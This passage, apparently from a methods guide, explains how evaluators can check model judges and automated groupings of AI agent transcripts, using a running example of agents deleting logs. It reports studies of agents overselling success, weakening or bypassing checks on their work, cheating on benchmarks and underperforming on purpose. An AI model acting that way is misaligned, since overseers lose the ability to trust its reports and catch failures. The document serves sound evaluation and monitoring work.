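A severity route takes staff time because most of the alerts for a rare failure will be false. The table below assumes that 3 of the 4,000 runs involve a deleted log and that a person needs ten minutes to review each transcript. The false-alarm rates and recall values are invented, but they show how the threshold affects the amount of review work.

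| Scores sent to a person | False-alarm rate | Recall | False alarms | Real cases found, on average | Chance of finding at least one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 5% | 0.95 | 200 | 2.9 | Over 99.9% | 34 hours |
| 4 or higher | 1% | 0.80 | 40 | 2.4 | 99.2% | 7 hours |
| Only 5 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 4 | 1.5 | 87.5% | 1 hour |

At a threshold of 4, about 94% of the transcripts sent to the reader would be false alarms. Reading them would still be a good use of seven hours, since reading all 4,000 transcripts would take 667 hours. If one deleted log is enough to start an investigation, even the strictest threshold does fairly well. The last two columns assume that misses are independent and that the recall values are accurate. An evaluator could estimate recall by planting known cases.

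*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example of false alarms, though its scores measured quality and not severity. A judge scored 81 of 1,500 predictions about repairs below 0.8, and people read all 81. A substantial share were not real errors, because they differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail.

The same rates would be unworkable on a much larger scale. With a million runs, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts came from tens of millions of runs, so its monitor must raise one for fewer than one run in 10,000. A second judge could reread the flagged transcripts and dismiss the obvious false alarms, but it would also dismiss some real cases. If the first judge caught 80% of the real cases and the second confirmed 90% of those, together they would catch 72%.

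Severity scores also can't replace the grouping step when harm shows up only across many items, as with click farms. Clio, for example, uncovered a network of automated accounts that used Claude to generate search-engine keywords, even though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

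## How can the result be checked?

An evaluator can check a grouping with a short program, by reading, by repeating it, by applying written rubrics, or by planting known failures. To see what each check would reveal, suppose the evaluator of the 1,000 judgements asked the model for counts and an assignment of runs to categories. The model reports 600 runs under "ran out of steps", 250 under "poor file management" and 150 under "broke the output format", a total of 1,000. But the assignment lists 588, 253 and 147 run numbers, a total of 988. The model left out 12 step-limit judgements and put the three deleted logs under "poor file management" with the wrong-file failures.

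| Check | Cost in the example | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting in code | A few minutes | 12 judgements are missing and all three counts are wrong | The deleted logs in the wrong category |
| Reading a sample | 15 minutes for 60 judgements, ten hours for 60 transcripts | Whether most members of each category belong there | The deleted logs, most of the time |
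| Repeating the grouping | Five calls with one prompt for all the judgements | Whether the deleted logs sometimes get their own category | Mistakes that every repeat makes |
| Applying written rubrics | Up to 4,000 judge calls, and 100 to 200 human labels per judged category | The deleted logs fit none of the categories | A second problem in a run that fits a rubric |
| Planting known failures | 20 edited transcripts and 20 repeats of the grouping step | How often a single serious failure reaches the report | Failures unlike the planted ones |

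The reading times assume four judgements a minute and ten minutes per transcript.

### Accounting in code

A program can compare the run numbers that went into the grouping step with those that came out:

```
missing  = input numbers that have no category
invented = assigned numbers that were not in the input
repeated = numbers that appear more than once
coverage = (inputs - missing) / inputs
```

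Here coverage is 988/1,000, or 98.8%. The program would list the 12 missing runs to retry and replace the model's counts with correct ones. If a judgement can belong to several categories, the same number may appear in more than one category but not twice in the same category.

The same accounting should cover the earlier steps. The example has 4,000 runs, 1,000 failures and 1,000 judgements. If there were fewer judgements than failures, the judge would have skipped some runs. This can happen when a judge fails to return valid structured output. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reports that one candidate judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, failed this way so often that the researchers had to discard it. According to Transluce, each step in Docent that uses a model has a table with one result row per input, so a missing result is easy to spot.

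The program should also count the distinct tasks or users in each category. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found that one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened or bypassed a review of its work. Without that count, readers might have thought the problem was spread evenly among users.

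Accounting can't detect a judgement in the wrong category. The three deleted logs have valid run numbers and appear exactly once, so they pass.

### Reading the cited runs, then a random sample

The quickest way to check the result by reading is to open the runs that the report cites. If they don't support the claim, the category needs work. Even if they do, the evaluator should read a random sample from each category, much as Anthropic's reviewers did with users' prompts. If 19 of 20 judgements sampled from a category belong there, the category's estimated precision is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 99.9%.

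An evaluator can check the grouping step by reading the judgements, but has to read the transcripts to check the judge. Judgements take far less time to read, so the evaluator can cover many more of them. A sample of 20 from the 253 judgements under "poor file management" has only a 22% chance of including a deleted log. Reading all 253 takes about an hour and would almost certainly reveal the deleted logs, provided that the judge described them properly. Reading all 1,000 judgements would take about four hours and is probably the best use of that time, but 100,000 would take more than 400 hours.

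The sample should also include runs that the pipeline set aside. The 12 unassigned judgements take three minutes to read. The 3,000 runs that passed the task are a larger omission, because the judge never evaluated them. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing unflagged cases whenever a judge reports only the cases it flags, and sampling across outcomes, categories and levels of certainty. If a person reads 60 random passing transcripts and finds no problem, the rate of problems among passing runs is probably below about 5%, which could still mean up to 150 cases.

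People can also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of silent failures in one agent system in regular use. The system had thousands of tests and hundreds of other automated checks. These stopped 87% of the incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones, and the best detector was a person reading the output. Results from one system may not generalise, but it makes sense that a check written after an incident would mostly catch repeats of it.

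### Repeating the grouping

Repeating the grouping step shows which categories depend on chance. The evaluator should first rerun the same prompt unchanged to measure the ordinary variation, then vary the order of the judgements, the model and the wording of the prompt one at a time. If groupings from shuffled lists differ no more than groupings from identical lists, the order has little effect. Docent reruns a step when its inputs change, so shuffling the list also prevents the tool from reusing stored results.

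Since the three deleted-log judgements barely affect the adjusted Rand index (ARI), it helps to look at individual judgements too. For every pair of judgements, a program can count the repeats in which both are in the same category. Suppose the three deleted-log judgements are together in all five repeats, but share a category with the wrong-file judgements in only three. They probably form a small separate group that the model sometimes merges with a larger one, so the evaluator should read them.

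If the model had an even chance of separating the deleted logs each time, at least one of five repeats would do so 97% of the time. But if the model is prompted for common failures, it might never separate them, and all five groupings would agree but share the same error. Every repeat also uses the same 1,000 judgements, so repetition can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

The evaluator should report unstable categories instead of quietly choosing the best-looking repeat. Under the reporting template for topica, a software library that finds topics in text, researchers repeat the analysis on resampled data, state how many topics were unstable and interpret those topics cautiously.

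Disagreement between models can help improve the instructions. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, ran several judges on the same transcripts and used the cases where they disagreed to find unclear rules in its rubric. It kept several judges in the final system because combining their scores reduced the effect of one judge's occasional errors. However, disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* used Claude Opus 4.6 after many unsatisfactory revisions with other models, partly because it classified the transcripts better.

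### Turning categories into rubrics

A category label such as "poor file management" is too vague to test. The evaluator can replace it with a written rubric that defines the failure and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. A judge then applies the rubric without seeing the earlier category assignment.

Writing the rubric is already a check, because the author has to decide whether deleting a log belongs in the category. If the new definition is "edited a file other than the one the task required", a model that matches the 1,000 judgements against the three definitions will find that those about deleted logs fit none of them and list them as unassigned. The matching takes only a few calls because the judgements are short.

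Applying the rubrics to all 4,000 transcripts costs much more but also covers the passing runs. It may still not reveal the deleted logs. At least one of the three agents also ran out of steps, so its transcript would match the rubric for that failure and wouldn't be on the unassigned list. The evaluator therefore needs to check the judgements as well as the transcripts.

Some categories don't need a model. *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and Shankar, recommends code wherever an objective rule can identify the failure. A program can read the number of steps from the log and test the output format. These two checks cover 747 of the 1,000 judgements. The program might find more step-limit runs than the 600 the judge reported, because the judge could name only one issue per run.

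Deciding whether a run edited the wrong file still takes judgement, so the evaluator has to compare the judge's labels with human ones. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 human labels for each kind of failure. Of these, 10% to 20% can serve as examples in the prompt, 40% to 45% are for improving the rubric, and the rest are for one final test. Ideally, the last two sets each contain 30 to 50 failures and as many clean runs. 100 labels are too few for this, because they leave at most 45 for the final test, which needs at least 60.

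If the judge catches 45 of 50 failures in the final test, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. Precision will be higher in such a test than on real data, where clean runs far outnumber failures. To estimate prevalence, the evaluator should put the judge's recall and specificity into the correction formula.

The final test has to use runs that did not influence the rubric. Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal judge on 400 samples and reported an F1 score of 0.998 for refusals and 99.0% accuracy across all four grades. One researcher labelled the samples, which seems acceptable because refusals are easy to recognise. The review also showed that some agents gave up and described the task as unsolvable, so the researchers added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the judge on the validation set again. The change was sensible, but it meant that the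 validation set had influenced the rubric and could no longer serve as an independent test.

A rubric that works for people may not be enough for a model. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), researchers refined a rubric for coding agents until human raters agreed closely, then gave the same text to a model judge, whose scores did not match the human ones well enough. The researchers kept the human scores fixed and revised the judge's instructions over several rounds to specify what evidence each score required and where the boundaries lay. On several dimensions, though not all, the judge then agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

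If people disagree about the labels, the rubric probably needs more work before anyone measures the judge. Atla's annotators, for example, hardly agreed when they chose from a fixed list. Dubois and colleagues recommend that raters not see the judge's answers or know what result the researcher expects.

Judges may lack information that the human raters have. CAISI found that its judges struggled to infer from a transcript whether the agent had solved the task, so it added the result to their input. On security challenges, the judges flagged legitimate solutions as cheating, and they became considerably more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. CAISI also started with deliberately "overzealous" judges and removed false positives later. This is the right order for a serious failure, because a person who reviews the flagged cases can reject false alarms but won't see the cases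 that the judges missed.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) points out that most tests of model judges score whole responses, and introduces a benchmark with human labels for every rubric. Categories need similarly detailed checks, because a judge that is accurate overall could still be poor at recognising one category, such as edits to the wrong file. The evaluator therefore needs separate accuracy figures for each category.

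### Planting known failures

Three deleted logs are far too few to measure recall, and an evaluator may not know about any of them. Planting avoids both problems by adding failures the evaluator already knows about.

Researchers have built several datasets of this kind. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was using models to monitor its tests for cheating and deliberate underperformance, but had no labelled transcripts to validate these monitors. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains transcripts with natural examples, transcripts in which METR prompted a model to behave in these ways, and runs confirmed to be clean. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs with inserted errors. The researchers checked every run by hand and discarded any that seemed invalid or unreasonable. *TRACE* (2026) reports tests on 60 simulated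 conversations with known causes of failure and 15 clean ones.

To test the whole pipeline, the evaluator has to plant the failure in a transcript, because planting a finished judgement tests only the grouping step. The inserted action also has to fit the rest of the transcript. For example, if an agent deletes a log, later commands can't show the log still in place.

Planting 20 deleted logs at once would be a mistake. With the three real ones, the grouping call would receive 23 similar judgements out of 1,020 and would probably give them their own category. The test would then measure how well the pipeline handles a failure with 23 cases, but the evaluator wants to know how well it handles a failure with one. Planting 20 different serious failures together has a similar problem, because the model might combine them under "safety violations".

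The evaluator should add one failure to the original 1,000 judgements, run the grouping step, record the result, and remove the failure before adding the next. Each planted failure should differ from the real deleted logs, or it would be grouped with them and no longer be a single case. The judge has to read only the 20 edited transcripts, since the other judgements don't change. Running the grouping step 20 times takes 20 calls with one prompt per run, or about 20,000 with cumulative grouping.

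The evaluator also has to define in advance what counts as finding a planted failure. A reasonable rule is that the report must describe the failure clearly enough for a reader to open that run. If the planted failure is a deleted log, "poor file management" would count as a miss. Someone who doesn't know what was planted should read the reports, because a person looking for a deleted log may see a hint of one in almost any phrase about files.

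If the reports describe 17 of the 20 planted failures, the estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 97%. This result is consistent with both a pipeline that misses about one serious failure in 30 and one that misses more than a third of them. Finding 85 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 76% to 91%. Even finding all 20 out of 20 would leave a lower limit of about 83%.

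The evaluator should record which step lost each failure. If the judge described 19 of the 20 correctly and the grouping step lost two more, adding a separate route for severe cases would help more than improving the judge. The judge's recall of 19 out of 20 helps correct the prevalence estimate, while the overall recall of 17 out of 20 indicates how likely a single serious failure is to reach a reader.

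Some repeats should contain no planted failure, to see whether the report mentions one anyway. If 15 such controls produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 18%.

Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, because an inserted error can leave telltale signs, as in Xu and Gao's tests. The test transcripts can also be much shorter than many agent runs; the longest conversations in *TRACE* have 16 steps. An evaluator should plant failures at different points in both long and short transcripts. *AI Evals* also warns that synthetic cases can't show how common a failure is in practice.

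*When Errors Become Narratives* recommends sabotaging safeguards to prove that they work. An evaluator can test the accounting program this way by deleting ten run numbers from the assignment and checking whether the program reports them as missing.

### How much should people read themselves?

In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) advise having a domain expert write free-form notes on at least 30 transcripts before seeing any suggestions from a model. Reading 30 transcripts at ten minutes each takes five hours. A model can then propose groupings and search a varied pool of about 100 transcripts for similar failures, while the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. This continues until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing existing ones.

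*AI Evals* gives two main reasons for a person to read the outputs first. Early suggestions from a model can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that depend on knowing the product. People also revise their idea of a good result as they read, which the guide calls "criteria drift". Someone might approve of a support agent that correctly passes refund requests to staff, and realise only after several conversations that customers find the process frustrating. A rubric written beforehand wouldn't include that frustration.

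This advice is presented as opinion about what usually works, based on experience with many companies and students. It is more convincing for common failures than for rare ones. Among the 1,000 failed runs, a random sample of 30 has about a 9% chance of including a deleted log, and a sample of 100 has about a 27% chance. An expert could easily stop learning anything new after 100 transcripts without having seen a deleted log. *AI Evals* suggests searching specifically for rare failures, for example by unusual length or a particular sequence of tool calls, and including some random transcripts in every batch.

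A few researchers read every transcript. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) is based on a manual analysis of all 900 transcripts, with categories developed during the reading. At ten minutes each, this would take 150 hours, and many ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Reading order can matter for people too. The researchers read the transcripts one model at a time, so they had to go back to check whether patterns from later models also appeared in earlier ones.

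Others automate every stage. Transluce offers an agent that judges transcripts, clusters the results and writes a report with citations, and its example prompts set the agent to accept changes to the plan automatically. One reason to automate is speed. *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior*, a Transluce post, describes how the lab found cheating on a software engineering benchmark in about 15 minutes. The other reason is coverage, since a model can read all 4,000 runs and a person usually can't. NIST says CAISI used AI reviewers because there were too many models and benchmarks to read every transcript by hand.

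People can take part in an automated analysis. Docent users can require approval for each step that uses a model, and can trace a claim through the plan to the runs it is based on. CAISI had people validate every instance of successful cheating that it reported.

Reviewing only the finished report is a weaker safeguard, because an expert can judge whether the report is clear and useful but has to go back to the transcripts to find out whether it left something out. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a set of agents that analyse transcripts and write the whole report. The researchers tested the agents on 50 failed runs from each of three benchmarks, and at least two experts rated the final report on each set.

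For a new evaluation, five hours of reading is little work compared with running an agent 4,000 times, and it improves the judge's questions. There is less reason to repeat all of it once the tasks and rubrics are settled. In either case, only an automated search is likely to cover every run, so people's remaining time is best spent on severe cases, unassigned cases and a random sample.

### Refining a rubric with a model

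Docent also lets a person and a model write the rubric together. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* explains that people can often recognise behaviour such as cheating without being able to define it, and that model judges may read a definition too literally. The user starts with a rough description, and an agent samples some transcripts, drafts a rubric with a decision procedure, and asks about unclear cases. The user can also label results the rubric got wrong, and the agent proposes changes to the rubric to fix them.

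Transluce now directs users to analysis plans instead, as it does for its older clustering feature. In an analysis plan, a coding agent writes the steps and the user reviews and edits them. With these plans, users have to think of the unclear cases themselves unless they ask the agent to look for them.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how much work a careful rubric can take. Transluce studied two behaviours: overselling success, and weakening or bypassing checks on the agent's work. Claude Fable drafted each rubric from a description and annotated transcripts, and the researchers reviewed the draft and rewrote it where necessary. They ran each rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases flagged as severe and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it.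 The researchers reviewed these disagreements and revised the rubric again.

The final judge, Claude Opus 5, found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%. Most of the checking targeted false positives, so the true rates could well be higher. The researchers themselves found it hard to detect when an agent misled the user by leaving something out, because this required checking the entire transcript.

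The rubric has a "tough call" field, which the judge marks when the arguments for and against are about equally strong. In one worked example, an agent listed a navigation link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page. The agent had written the link and deployed it successfully, so the statement was probably true but unverified. An evaluator with little time could read the tough calls first.

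### Human and model work on health-care interviews

*Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026), a study outside AI evaluation, compared the two kinds of work more directly. It used models to help analyse 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 American health centres.

In one task, researchers summarised each centre by hand in short bullet points. GPT-4o then sorted the points into themes without rewording them, and put any that didn't fit under "miscellaneous" so that none were lost. The researchers kept most of the themes but gave them more descriptive names. The "miscellaneous" group often contained vague points or points under the wrong topic, which helped the researchers see where a team might have misunderstood a definition.

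The researchers did not use the model's written conclusions as final output. The model reported that the use of remote appointments varied between centres and that diabetes often requires in-person visits. A researcher working from the same points also noticed that one centre had solved this problem with a clinic run by medical assistants, which was the finding other centres could use. The model also included every point, whether or not it was new or useful.

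Two researchers each summarised one topic by hand and a similar one with the model's help. With the model, one researcher took 30% less time and the other took 55% less. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from two people and two topics.

The second task was to find passages on 19 topics in the full transcripts, about 1.3 million words. The model had to support each point with a quotation, and a script checked that the quotation was in the transcript. The researchers noticed that the model followed examples in the question too closely and reported good practices more readily than problems, so they asked each question with and without examples and added a question about barriers. An evaluator could similarly ask a judge what the agent did that it should not have done, separately from why it failed the task.

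The model sometimes picked the same quotations as a researcher but overgeneralised from them, presenting one person's view as true of the whole centre. The researchers therefore used its summaries mainly to find passages and often went back to the interviews. This still saved a lot of time. They had nine months, and they estimated that one person would have needed nearly two years to do everything by hand.

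Ronaghi and colleagues considered the method good enough when its results differed from manual ones about as much as two researchers' results would. They relied on their own judgement and did not measure how much two researchers differ. The models they used are now old, and newer ones may write better conclusions. Still, the study supports letting a model sort the material while people who have read some of it decide what it means.

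### What a published report should disclose

CAISI's report on cheating is a good model for describing such results. NIST warns that false negatives are possible and describes the figures as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". It also encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least a representative subset, and to describe their review methods when they can't. A report based on grouped judgements should include:

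- the number of tasks, runs per task, failed runs, judged runs and unassigned judgements
- the models used for judging and grouping, with their full prompts and rubrics
- whether a program did the counting, and whether a run could have more than one category
- the number of runs and tasks in each category, with links to example transcripts
- every confirmed severe case, listed individually
- how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and whether they read any before seeing the model's categories
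- precision and recall for each category, with sample sizes and intervals
- which categories changed when the evaluator repeated the grouping
- how many planted failures the pipeline found, and what kinds they were
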